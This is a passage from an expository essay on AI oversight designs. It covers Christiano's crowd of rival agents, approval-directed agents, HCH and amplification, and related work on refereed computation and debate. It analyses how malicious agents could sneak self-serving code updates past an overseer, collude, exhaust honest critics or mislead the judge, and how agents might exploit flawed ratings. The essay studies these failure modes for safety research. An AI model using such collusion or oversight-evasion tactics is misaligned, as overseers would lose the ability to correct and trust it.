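Any agent can propose one action and challenge the next, unlike the teams in *Adversarial collaboration*, which have fixed roles. A bad proposal has nine potential critics. The overseer doesn't have to know which of them are helpful, since a malicious agent that exposes a bad proposal is just as useful to him.

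### One round in points

The essay contains no numbers, so the figures in this example are invented. Each agent starts with 100 points, and a point is worth a minute of the overseer's time. Agent 3, which is malicious, spends 5 points on computing power and writes an update to the program that runs the scheme. The agent claims that the overseer would approve of the update and award it 20 points. If nobody objects, agent 3 ends with 115 points and the scheme installs the update.

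Agent 7, which is helpful, spends 4 points studying the update. It finds that the new code would let agent 3 read the other agents' work, so it challenges the update. Both agents then bet on what the overseer would conclude. If agent 7 puts its chance of winning at 95% and agent 3 puts its own at 5%, they agree on the odds, and the overseer can reject the update without hearing the argument. Agent 3 pays 15 points in compensation. It now has 80 points and agent 7 has 111.

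Agent 3 might instead expect to confuse the overseer and put its chance of winning at 60%. The two estimates now add up to 155%, and the overseer can profit from the excess over 100%, as Judy did when Alice and Bob were both confident. Suppose that hearing the argument takes 11 minutes. The overseer sells each agent a ticket that pays 20 points if that agent wins, charging agent 3 12 points and agent 7 19 points. He collects 31 points, pays out 20 and keeps 11, which covers his time. If he sides with agent 7, agent 3 loses another 12 points for its bluff. If he sides with agent 3, agent 3 gains from both the bet and the update.

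| What happens | Agent 3 | Agent 7 | Update installed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies or challenges the update | 115 | 100 | Yes |
| Agent 7 challenges, and the odds agree | 80 | 111 | No |
| The overseer hears the argument and sides with agent 7 | 68 | 112 | No |
| The overseer hears the argument and sides with agent 3 | 123 | 77 | Yes |

If agent 3 cared only about points and always backed down when another agent challenged it, the attempt would be worthwhile only if it escaped challenge more than 57% of the time. A malicious agent may care more about the update than about the points, but its budget limits it to five attempts at 20 points each, and agent 7 gains points every time. Christiano thinks that if the malicious agents try to interfere significantly, the helpful ones will probably be able to extract points from them.

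But nine malicious agents could make 45 attempts between them, and one success might be enough, because an update can change how the agents gain and lose points. They could also use up agent 7's points with harmless proposals. Each inspection costs it 4 points and earns nothing unless it finds a fault, so 100 points are enough for only 25 inspections. To cover its costs from compensation alone, agent 7 would have to find faults in more than a quarter of the proposals it studies. It could earn more by proposing useful actions of its own, but the essay does not set prices that would guarantee this.

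The last row of the table shows a greater danger. If agent 3, the malicious one, can persuade the overseer, it takes points from agent 7, the helpful one, and each defeat leaves agent 7 less able to object again. Christiano does not claim to have solved this. He calls arguments "the key ingredient of the proposal" and relies on wagers like those between Alice and Bob to settle them efficiently. Asked whether the whole scheme would work, he writes, "I'd guess that it would work iff the arguments worked", where "iff" means "if and only if".

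He does suggest that the agents could use the scheme to fix its own flaws. If an honest agent sees that malicious ones can manipulate the setup, it can propose a change, provided its initial budget is large enough to convince the overseer. This could fix a bad rule about prices or budgets, but not a judge who believes the wrong side, because the honest agent would have to persuade that same judge.

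Christiano says that collusion "becomes a significant concern" when agents care only about collecting points. Ten such agents could each do 2 points' worth of work, charge 20 points for it and never challenge one another. Any one of them could break the agreement and collect compensation, but the others could then retaliate by challenging its inflated prices. A helpful agent among them would challenge those prices and would not be tempted by a share of the proceeds. Christiano offers no remedy for the case where every agent is purely self-interested.

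### "Amplifying" helpful agents

Christiano agrees that if the arguments work well, the overseer might use them to find out which agents are helpful and get rid of the rest. Although that might seem simpler, he gives several reasons for studying the mixed crowd.

It may be very hard to work out which agents want to be helpful. Perhaps none is reliably helpful in every context, or one is but the overseer can't easily tell. He might still want useful work from them in the meantime. The agents could also help with the search by proposing the steps of an investigation, rather than arguing over whether agent 7 is trustworthy. The overseer would then only have to decide whether he approves of each step. Christiano thinks it is generally easier to define a process for finding something out than to find it out directly, so the arguments would have less to establish.

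His other reason is that a crowd with a few helpful members might behave like one helpful agent. He writes this as (helpful + ?) → (helpful), where the question mark stands for the agents whose motives are unknown. He thinks this step could also help build a helpful agent in the first place. It might work at a lower level, perhaps among the parts of a single agent, or the overseer might repeat it to "amplify" slightly helpful agents into very helpful ones.

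He does not describe how the repetition would work. The overseer could perhaps treat one crowd as a single agent and put it into a larger crowd, but this would carry over its errors. Christiano later used the name "amplification" for a different procedure without rival agents, but the essay already contains the hope of building a trustworthy system from weaker parts by repeating one step.

### Other proposals for AI systems that check each other

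The idea of using AI systems to check one another is much older than Christiano's essays. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mostly about molecular machines, the engineer Eric Drexler predicted that when people build intelligent machines, "we will use them to check and balance one another". He compared this to the separation of powers in a constitution.

Drexler's main concern was reliability. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair. With six cables the bridge would last about ten years, and with ten cables it would last more than ten million years. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the same principle to software by having several programmers solve a problem independently and letting their programs vote on the answer.

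Drexler extends the principle to the parts of an AI system, some of which make shaky guesses while others discard the bad ones. He draws on "The Scientific Community Metaphor", a paper by William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which recommends modelling AI programs on the proposers, supporters and critics in science. Drexler argues that more proposers make good ideas more common and more critics make bad ideas more vulnerable.

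He also describes an "Agora system", in which many independent programs sell services to one another. Some suggest changes to a design and others analyse them. EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists a 1988 paper that he wrote with Mark Miller on "Agoric open systems". Like Christiano's crowd, the Agora has proposers, critics and a currency, but its programs earn money by being useful to one another, while earnings in Christiano's crowd depend on what a human overseer would approve.

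Drexler points out that redundancy works when the parts are truly independent, and that a dozen spare parts are useless if they share a fatal design error. A team B that shares A's mental state would see everything A was planning, but it might also have A's blind spots, and nobody would warn the employer of an error that neither could recognise. The calculation about cables also depends on the cables breaking by chance, whereas malicious agents could choose to fail together. A vote among Christiano's ten programs would be useless if eight of them were malicious, but in his scheme a single honest challenger can defeat a proposal if the overseer judges the argument correctly.

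Drexler has since argued that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems, and that his argument does not require any limit on their intelligence. The two essays offer some support for the idea that having more agents makes collusion harder. Teams A and B can collude if just one critic stays silent, while in the crowd all nine potential challengers must stay silent. But the extra agents add little protection if they are copies of one program and reason the same way.

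Taylor and colleagues discuss a checker whose objections no human has to judge. System A answers questions, and system B tries to tell its answers from those of a human. Training rewards A for fooling B, so A learns to answer as the human would. This method applies the generative adversarial models that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It fails if B is too weak. If B can judge grammar but not content, A will learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. Like team A under scrutiny, the answering system learns to avoid only the faults that its critic can detect.

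For the plagiarised novel, Taylor and colleagues turn to Christiano's 2016 suggestion that the AI produce a report with each piece of work to help the overseer evaluate it. The report on the novel might list the books the AI had borrowed from. Ideally, the AI would act as its own critic, making the report as informative as possible even if that lowered the novel's score. But Taylor and colleagues see no general way to say what a report should contain. A form with spaces for plagiarism and hidden messages would miss an offence that nobody had thought of. Team B has an advantage here because it can raise any objection.

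Two undated follow-ups on the same website develop this idea. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a rule that forbids an action if some explanation would reveal it to be worse than it first appears. For a plagiarised text, that explanation could be the set of books it copied. The rule resembles requiring an answer to withstand every possible criticism, but someone still has to find the explanation. *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes an experiment in which the agent gives the overseer a copy of its own predictive network, which the overseer can run to see how much the agent is deceiving it. The agent can add random noise to the copy, and the amount it adds indicates how honest it is.

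Taylor and colleagues call this problem informed oversight, and they raised it because of Christiano's approval-directed agents. An agent that does whatever its overseer would rate highly is only as safe as the ratings. As the plagiarised novel shows, an overseer can give the wrong rating even when she is more intelligent than the system.

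## Approval-directed agents and amplification, 2014–2017

While Christiano looked for ways to settle arguments between AI systems, he also tried to improve the overseer's judgement so that she could rate a system's work without hearing arguments about it. This work began with approval-directed agents in 2014 and had led to amplification by 2016. Several of the posts include opponents, but mostly as a test or a safeguard.

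### Ratings instead of goals

In *Approval directed agents*, posted on 1 December 2014, Christiano proposed that an AI system, Arthur, estimate how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating. Most people who worried about advanced AI expected it to pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to humans. Christiano thought this was dangerous because a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and have a reason to conceal the mistake.

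If Arthur could assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language, the procedure would be simple. For each action, Arthur would predict how Hugh would rate it from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh rarely has to give a real rating, so one person can oversee many systems. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, hindsight and many assistants.

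The weakness is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh. A chess program that worked this way would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests that Hugh could rate much smaller choices, such as which line of play the program should explore next. If Hugh could think hard about each of billions of these decisions, the whole system might be much smarter than he is.

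Hugh's ratings also have to allow for what Arthur doesn't know. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so it crosses. Hugh should therefore penalise needless caution only slightly. If he gives 0.995 for staying put when the bridge was safe, Arthur expects just over 0.995 for staying and 0.99 for crossing, so it stays. Christiano adds that Hugh should mark down a crossing that was risky given what Arthur knew, even if the bridge held.

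Christiano expected these agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work half-heartedly, and Hugh would soon notice. But Hugh might also rate an action highly because he misunderstood it, and an agent that searched for high ratings might find just those actions. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and would have no reason to look for errors in Hugh's ratings. Christiano did not know whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without giving it internal goals. He thought this was probably the most important question to follow up.

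### An overseer who can consult the agent

An approval-directed agent needs a clever overseer, and *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an undated follow-up, explains how to get one. While the overseer, Hugh, is rating an action by the agent, Arthur, he can ask another instance of Arthur for help. That instance also acts on Hugh's predicted ratings, and Hugh can again ask Arthur for help when giving those ratings.

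Developers could train this system from examples. The system asks the real Hugh to rate a random sample of the actions Arthur proposes, and a model of his judgement learns from his ratings. Arthur is of little help at first, but as it improves, Hugh and Arthur together become a better overseer, and the ratings that Arthur learns from improve as well. This loop could also preserve mistakes, since an error that both of them make would enter the ratings and then the next version of Arthur.

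In a post of 29 January 2016, Christiano named the idealised version of this regress HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, with suggesting a recursive acronym. Suppose Hugh has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. He can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano thought HCH was the best way so far to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

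He also defined versions that developers could build, which replace the perfect imitation with an imperfect substitute. The substitute could be an algorithm that predicts what the human would say, a system trained to give answers that the human will rate highly after consulting it, or a market whose participants predict the human's answer. The market resembles the wagers of 2014, where the arguers' odds indicate what Judy would conclude. None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would reflect the human's judgement. He also saw a tension between this aim and capability, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve the human's interests.

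### One question, split twice

HCH works only if the people in it divide the work sensibly. A good rule is for each Hugh to answer his question if he can, and otherwise to split it into easier questions, put each to a copy of himself, and combine the replies. If every Hugh instead passed on his question unchanged, the chain would never end and nobody would answer anything.

Suppose Hugh is taking his family of two adults and two children to the coast for three nights and wants to know whether it is cheaper to drive or take the train. Each copy of Hugh has a few minutes, enough to look up one fact or do one short sum. The prices here are invented.

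Hugh splits the question into the cost of driving and the cost of the train, and gives each part to a copy. Neither copy can answer in the time allowed, so both split their questions again. The first asks three more copies for the length of the return journey (600 km), the car's fuel consumption (7 litres per 100 km) and the price of fuel (€1.80 a litre). This copy works out that the journey takes 42 litres and reports a cost of €75.60. The second asks two more copies for the return fares, which are €40 for an adult and €15 for a child, and reports €110. Hugh concludes that driving is cheaper by about €34.

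Each person sees only the question he received and the replies to the questions he asked. Hugh never learns the price of fuel, and the copy of him who looks it up doesn't know that anyone is planning a holiday. This way, a group can answer a question that no member could answer alone in the time available.

This answer took eight people, but the number grows quickly with depth. Splitting each question into three subquestions, ten levels deep, would take 88,573 people. A practical scheme must avoid running the whole tree for every question.

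### Training a model on the combined answer

*Capability amplification*, which Christiano posted on 2 October 2016, describes how to use splitting as a step in training. Amplification turns an AI system A into a better but much slower system, A⁺, by letting a person use A and any other tools to answer a question.

In his example, the person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, a question A cannot answer by itself. The person asks A how to measure solubility, then how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water, and then how much sugar. A replies that 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar will dissolve, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

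A⁺ can be very inefficient. Christiano supposes that A takes one second to answer, while A⁺ may take up to a day, long enough for one copy of A to answer 86,400 questions. The person can run any number of copies, and in the more elaborate versions the copies can create assistants of their own.

Developers then train a faster system. They start with A₀, which does nothing, so A₀⁺ is the person working alone. They train a new agent, A₁, on a reward defined by A₀⁺. The person then works with A₁, and this pair provides the reward for training A₂. In the holiday example, if the person has a few minutes each time, the rounds might go as follows.

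| Round | Hugh's assistant | Hardest question they can answer together | Agent that learns to answer it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | How much fuel does the car use? | A₁ |
| 2 | A₁ | What does driving cost? | A₂ |
| 3 | A₂ | Is driving cheaper than the train? | A₃ |

A₃ answers the original question in one step. In each round, Hugh does only the top level of splitting, because the assistant has already learned to do everything below it. An extra level therefore requires one more round of training, instead of multiplying the number of people needed.

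Christiano admitted that his account was very informal and left many technical difficulties open. Even when the combined answers are good, training can go wrong because the new agent may learn something other than what the answers were meant to teach. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post of 19 October 2017, compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. The program used a neural network repeatedly to search through possible moves, which let it choose better moves than the network could alone, and then trained the network to predict the search's choices. The search corresponds to amplification. The post suggests that researchers could test solutions to the amplification problem within the same design to get evidence on what works. One commenter thought that making the training step safe was the hardest part of the approach.

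AlphaGo Zero also trained by playing against itself. Amplification has a counterpart to the program's search but none to its opponent.

### Questions that resist splitting

For amplification to work, the person and the assistants have to be able to build any skill they need out of smaller ones. Christiano calls a limit an obstruction if they cannot get past it however often they repeat the process. One example is a function that exists only in a person's head. The only way to learn its value for a string of bits, which is either 0 or 1, is to read her the string, one bit per second, and hear her answer. If the amplification procedure lasts 100 seconds, nobody can ever learn the value for a string of 101 bits. Breaking the string up doesn't help, because the value for the whole can't be worked out from the values for shorter strings. This wouldn't matter if the function were random noise,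 but Christiano worried about the case where it held information about how to make accurate predictions.

His other example is a textbook on general relativity written by many people, each of whom works for only one day and has never seen calculus before. Perhaps no one could learn the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

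Christiano considers this the most interesting obstruction for experiments with people, and his discussion of it brings argument into the work on amplification. He refers readers to the closely related problem of evaluating experts' arguments quickly, which he says involves most of the same difficulties and may be easier to study. He doubts that judging an argument is really much easier than solving a problem from scratch, since a group that can evaluate arguments can also create them together much more easily.

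By October 2016, he regarded judging arguments and splitting up questions as nearly the same problem. But he was using arguments as a test case for collaboration, and did not propose training AI systems by having them argue. He also thought amplification looked less tractable than the other problems he had outlined, and that it was unlikely to suit machine learning researchers but might suit people with a philosophical bent.

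### Opponents in the posts

Hugh, the overseer in the 2014 essay, can have many assistants but has no critic. Christiano suggests that Arthur could advise Hugh in real time or oversee its own successor. Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, but nobody argues for either action. In comments from 2018, Christiano describes a version of amplification in which the AI produces two answers and the human picks the better one.

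These posts also address informed oversight without an opponent. To catch a subtle fault, such as the plagiarism in the novel, the overseer must know what the agent knows. Christiano noted in 2014 that Hugh might need to understand what Arthur was thinking and why. He suggested giving Hugh enough time and resources to follow Arthur's reasoning, letting several instances of Hugh keep one another informed as it developed, or having Hugh approve only internal changes he could understand. Amplification also helps, because the assistants come from the previous round of training and should know almost as much as the agent they help to rate. Christiano's 2016 post still describes informed oversight as a separate problem, whose solution would need to be combined with amplification.

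He also names adversarial training, in which someone looks for inputs that make a system fail and the system then learns from them. The 2016 post does not describe how this search would work. In security, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses are called a red team.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* deals with AI systems that are too weak to imitate a person exactly but may be clever enough to manipulate one who is rating them. Christiano adds a third character, Eva, an AI system that evaluates the other two. Hugh and Arthur both carry out a task, and Eva guesses which result came from which. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Arthur can copy, so that he passes for Arthur. When Eva guesses correctly, it gets a reward of 1 and Arthur gets −1. When it guesses wrongly, the rewards are reversed, so the game between Arthur and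 Eva is zero-sum.

The companion post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the AI cannot learn to. Eva may adopt the rule that any player who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this rule may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could otherwise match the human's score. To avoid this, the human inspects Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, so Eva has to look for another way to tell the human from the AI.

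Arthur can learn the task only if there is some way of doing it that both he and Hugh can use. In Christiano's example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns nothing. For the same reason, Arthur could not learn to outperform an unaided human. But Hugh can use AI assistants when he demonstrates the task, and Christiano suspected that the results could then far exceed human ability.

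After training, the system normally carries out Arthur's action without consulting anyone. Occasionally it pauses and calls in Hugh, either at random or because another AI system, which Christiano calls "adversarial", flags a possible error by Arthur. Hugh prepares his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. The adversarial system looks for Arthur's mistakes, as a red team would, but it only raises an alarm. Hugh doesn't hear its reasons or decide whether it was right. Eva may explain its guesses to Hugh, but only so that he can learn to make his actions look more like Arthur's.

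Both posts probably date from 2015 or early 2016, though the copies are undated. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and Christiano's 2016 post cites a grant from the institute with a 2015 number. The index to Christiano's blog was last updated on 2 February 2016, though posts may have been added to the blog later.

### Two learners with opposed rewards

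Yudkowsky objected to this way of designing systems, arguing that anyone who doesn't know how to accomplish a goal safely with one AI should not imagine they can do it with two or more. Christiano replied in *On heterogeneous objectives* (the copy is also undated) that developers already build self-driving cars from parts, such as vision and route planning, that train on separate objectives, because nobody can write down a precise measure of good driving.

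Christiano took the risk of collusion more seriously, and illustrated it with two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, it gets 1 point and the thief loses 2. Each agent gains by stopping the other, but if both steal every day, each gains 1 point a day when neither interferes and loses 1 when both do. Agents that meet repeatedly may therefore learn to leave each other alone, and Christiano lists several other ways they might cooperate even if they met only once.

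He thought the usual training methods would not produce this cooperation. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts an agent slightly so that it would have done better in the situations it just faced. It doesn't reward the agent for influencing which situations arise. An agent that let the other steal a cookie would have done better by stopping the theft, so training pushes it to interfere, even if this makes the other agent less tolerant the next day. The guarantee behind this argument holds only for convex problems, in which every small improvement leads towards the best solution. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano accepted that this might cause problems.

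He also suggested a system in which "two learners play a zero-sum game", with the desired behaviour defined as the point at which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Since one learner gains almost exactly what the other loses, they have little to gain by cooperating. Of the posts in this line, this comes closest to the design of debate, but he did not specify what the learners would do, and no human judge chooses the winner.

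In a 2018 discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano said that in 2015 his main argument for debates had been that a debater could lead the judge to an error deep inside a tree of questions. None of these posts, some of which may date from 2015, makes that argument. If he published it that year, the text is hard to find.

### The question nobody asks

In that discussion, Irving pointed out that the person splitting up a question may struggle to think of the subquestion that would expose a flaw. This can happen even when every answer in the tree is correct. In the holiday example, Hugh asked about the journey, the fuel and the fares, but not about parking, and his copies made no mistakes. If parking at the coast costs €25 a night, three nights add €75 to the cost of driving, which makes the train about €41 cheaper. Training would then teach A₃ the wrong answer, and Hugh would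 rely on it in the next round.

Hugh could ask his assistant what else he should ask, and Christiano mentions such questions. But the assistant has learned from Hugh and his earlier assistants, so if parking never occurred to them, it may not occur to the assistant either. The scheme doesn't specifically reward anyone for pointing out what Hugh has forgotten.

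## Older research on judging between rival arguers

In the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists began studying what a weak judge can learn from two parties when one gains by exposing the other's errors. Their first results were abstract ones about proofs, but by 2011 they had a working method for checking computations on rented servers.

### One prover or two

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has very little. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, so it asks questions, including random ones that the prover cannot predict. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that one prover can convince such a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, so a weak judge does not always need two arguers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long.

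Other researchers gave the verifier two provers who want opposite verdicts. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which extends the idea to assessing machine-learning models, lists a 1988 paper by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz as its earliest predecessor. In 1997 Feige and Kilian showed that two competing provers can settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds of questions than a single prover needs, according to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023).

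Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another reason for a second prover, which matters more when the judge is a person. The single-prover results work for problems with an exact mathematical definition, because the verifier can turn the definition into algebra and test it at random points. Human judgement has no such definition, so the verifier can only ask a person questions and see her answers, treating her as a black box. Shamir's theorem no longer holds for computations that can consult a black box. Two competing provers can still help, because they can narrow their dispute to a single question for the verifier to ask the person.

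Feige and Kilian's proof uses a kind of algebra that does not work with black boxes. Their result therefore shows that competition can save time on mathematical problems, but it does not directly support debates before a human judge.

### Two servers and one wrong step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, applied the idea to cloud computing. A client with a weak computer sends the same program to two powerful servers, and they report different results. The client can't run the whole program to see which is right, but it assumes that at least one server is honest.

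A program runs as a sequence of small steps, each of which changes the computer's state, meaning everything in its memory. Both servers started from the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a step before which their states match and after which they differ. The client finds this step by repeatedly halving the stretch in dispute, as van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain in *VerSum*, a 2014 paper on a related system. The client asks both servers for their state after half the steps. If the states match, the dispute lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first.

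Suppose that the program takes 1,024 steps and one server makes a mistake at step 700, so that all its later states are wrong.

| Halving | Client asks for the state after step | Do the servers match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
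| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 and 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Ten halvings narrow the dispute to step 700, with the servers agreeing on the state before that step but not on the state after it. The client runs step 700 itself from the agreed state and rejects the server whose answer doesn't match, so it runs only one of the program's 1,024 steps. Doubling the length of the program adds only one halving, so a program of about a million steps needs 20 halvings and one of about a trillion needs 40.

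A dishonest server can also lie during the search, for example by reporting a correct state after step 768 to hide its mistake at step 700. This only moves the search to another part of the program, because the server still has to get from a state that matches the honest server's to a final result that doesn't. The search ends at a state on which the two servers agree, followed by one on which they disagree. The honest server's states are always correct, so the agreed state is correct and the dishonest server's next state is wrong. The client therefore doesn't need to know in advance which server to trust.

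### Short fingerprints of large states

A computer's state can fill gigabytes, which is too much for the client to read ten times. The servers instead send a hash, a short string calculated from the state. The hash must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash. A server that has sent a hash is therefore committed to that state and cannot later claim a different one.

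The client also has to check the last step without loading the whole memory. The servers therefore build a Merkle tree by dividing the memory into blocks, hashing each block, and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that a block belongs to a state, a server sends only the block and the hashes beside the path from it to the top. With about a million blocks, the path has 20 levels. A single step of a program reads and changes very little memory, so the client needs only a few of these proofs.

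Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin that ran Windows programs, tested it on commercial cloud servers and found it practical. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs only one round of questions and doesn't depend on hashing. This protocol covers a narrower class of computations, broadly those that split well into parts that run at the same time, and builds on Feige and Kilian's techniques.

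The same method works with more servers, even if most of them are dishonest and cooperate. If nine out of ten servers are dishonest, a majority vote would give the wrong answer, but the client can find the right answer in at most nine searches, because each search eliminates at least one dishonest server and never the honest one. Christiano's crowd of ten programs has a similar advantage, but his overseer has to judge an argument, whereas the client can work out the last step with certainty.

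### When the steps are subquestions

*VerSum* adapts the search to programs made of functions that call one another, which is closer to how Hugh splits questions. In one of its examples, F(x) = G(x) + H(x), where G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. To find F(5), a server calls G(5), which calls H(10) and gets 11, so G(5) is 22. The server then finds that H(5) is 6 and returns 28.

Each server keeps a list of these calls and results in order. Suppose the second server's list gives G(5) as 24. The client searches the lists and finds that they match up to H(10) = 11 and then differ. It doubles 11, gets 22 and rejects the second server. It doesn't recalculate H(10), because both servers gave the same answer.

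In *VerSum*, the program fixes the subquestions, whereas Hugh chooses his own. If a server leaves out a call that F requires, the next line of its list is wrong, and the search will find the error. Hugh has no program that requires him to include parking in the cost of driving, so he can leave it out without breaking a rule.

The servers also have to do extra work so that they can prove each step. In the *VerSum* prototype, a server that processed 14 GB of Bitcoin transaction records created about 365 GB of data for this purpose. An honest server does this work even if nobody challenges it.

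### Paying for honesty instead of assuming it

If both servers are dishonest and report the same wrong result, the client sees no dispute and accepts it. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) replaces the assumption that one server is honest with the assumption that each server, which it calls a prover, tries to maximize its profit after computing costs.

The verifier asks two provers to run the same program and commit privately to their results. If the results match, it pays each a modest fee. If they differ, it finds the disputed step, pays the winner a much larger prize and pays the loser nothing. Suppose running the program costs a prover 4, the fee is 10 and the prize is 100. Two honest provers each earn 6. If they instead agree on an invented answer without running the program, each earns 10, so both would prefer to cheat. But if one of them secretly runs the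 program and reports the truth, it earns 96 and the other earns nothing, so neither can trust the other to keep to the plan.

The two provers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. Kong and colleagues prove that honest computation is in effect the only equilibrium, the only situation in which neither prover can gain by changing its strategy alone. When both provers are honest, the verifier only checks that their answers match. The threat of a search keeps the provers honest, so the verifier almost never has to carry one out.

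The proof allows the provers to talk to each other but not to make binding promises about sharing money. With the figures above, if two provers could enforce a contract, one would lose on purpose and they would split the 96 left from the 100 after costs, getting 48 each instead of 6. Christiano's teams A and B could share the payment for a defeated plan in much the same way.

Irving and colleagues rejected any shared reward for the debaters because it would encourage collusion. Kong and colleagues can reward provers for agreeing because a prover that stops colluding can prove its case conclusively, but a debater who does so has to convince a human judge, who may believe the other side.

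Kong and colleagues also describe TrueBit, a system in which anyone can post an answer to a computation along with a deposit. Anyone else can challenge the answer before a deadline, and an answerer who fails to defend it loses the deposit. They point out that answerers do best if they guess a small fraction of the time instead of doing the work. This is probably because checking costs money and pays only when there is an error to find. If every answer were correct, nobody would bother to check and guessing would become safe, which is the same problem agent 7 has in Christiano's crowd.

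### A prover who bets against nobody

Azar and Micali found a way to get the truth from one self-interested prover. In their example, as Kong and colleagues explain it, the verifier wants to know how many ways of answering *n* yes-or-no questions satisfy a given logical formula. There are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, far too many for the verifier to try. The prover reports the fraction of combinations that satisfy the formula. The verifier picks one combination at random, tests it, and pays the prover according to how well the reported fraction predicted the result.

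The payment follows a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest average payment for reporting the true probability. One such rule pays 1 minus the square of the difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the one combination the verifier tests satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. If the true fraction of combinations that satisfy the formula is 0.25, an honest prover earns 0.8125 on average, while a prover that reports 0.5 earns 0.75.

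This resembles Christiano's bets, because the prover is paid for predicting the result of a check that takes little computation. The prover has no opponent to collude with. But with 100 questions, a prover that miscounts by one combination loses only about one part in 10⁶⁰ of its average payment, which is too little to ever justify the work of an exact count. Adding an opponent avoids this problem, because the opponent can win the whole dispute by exposing even a tiny error.

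### From machine steps to human judgements

Irving and colleagues give the same halving search as an example of a debate. Alice says what state a simulation reaches after *n* steps and after *n*/2 steps. Bob says which half contains a lie, Alice gives the state at the middle of that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about only one step. Bob chooses which half to examine, so the judge doesn't have to compare two sets of states as the client does.

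Two honest servers always report the same state, bit for bit, but two honest people would rarely give identical accounts of an argument's halfway point. If two economists summarized the evidence on the minimum wage, the digital fingerprints of their summaries would differ even if they agreed about everything.

Another difference is that the halving search assumes each step has only one correct outcome, which isn't true when a simulation involves chance. If a simulation includes 100 coin flips and Alice reports that every one came up heads, Bob can't win by challenging any single flip, because heads is always plausible, even though the chance of 100 heads is less than one in 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues recognised this problem and noted that including the random numbers in the question would make the simulation predictable again. But they thought that AI agents probably couldn't learn to play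 the resulting game, and they left the problem open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved a version of this problem in 2023. One debater states the probability of each uncertain outcome, and each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the result to decide the outcome. Neither debater can control the result as long as the other's number is random. If the opponent thinks a stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge estimates the probability by putting the same question to people many times.

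The number of human judgements needed provably doesn't grow with the length of the computation. One example is an AI system drafting a long contract, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. No expert could read every draft in training, but a person might only need to check a fixed number of sentences.

The judge may need a fixed number of samples, but that number can still be large. The protocol's formula, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) reproduce in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, depends on a number K that measures how much small errors in the stated probabilities can affect the final answer. When K is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. Mathematicians often choose the constants in such formulas to make a proof easier, so a practical version might need far fewer samples, but the theorem does not establish how many.

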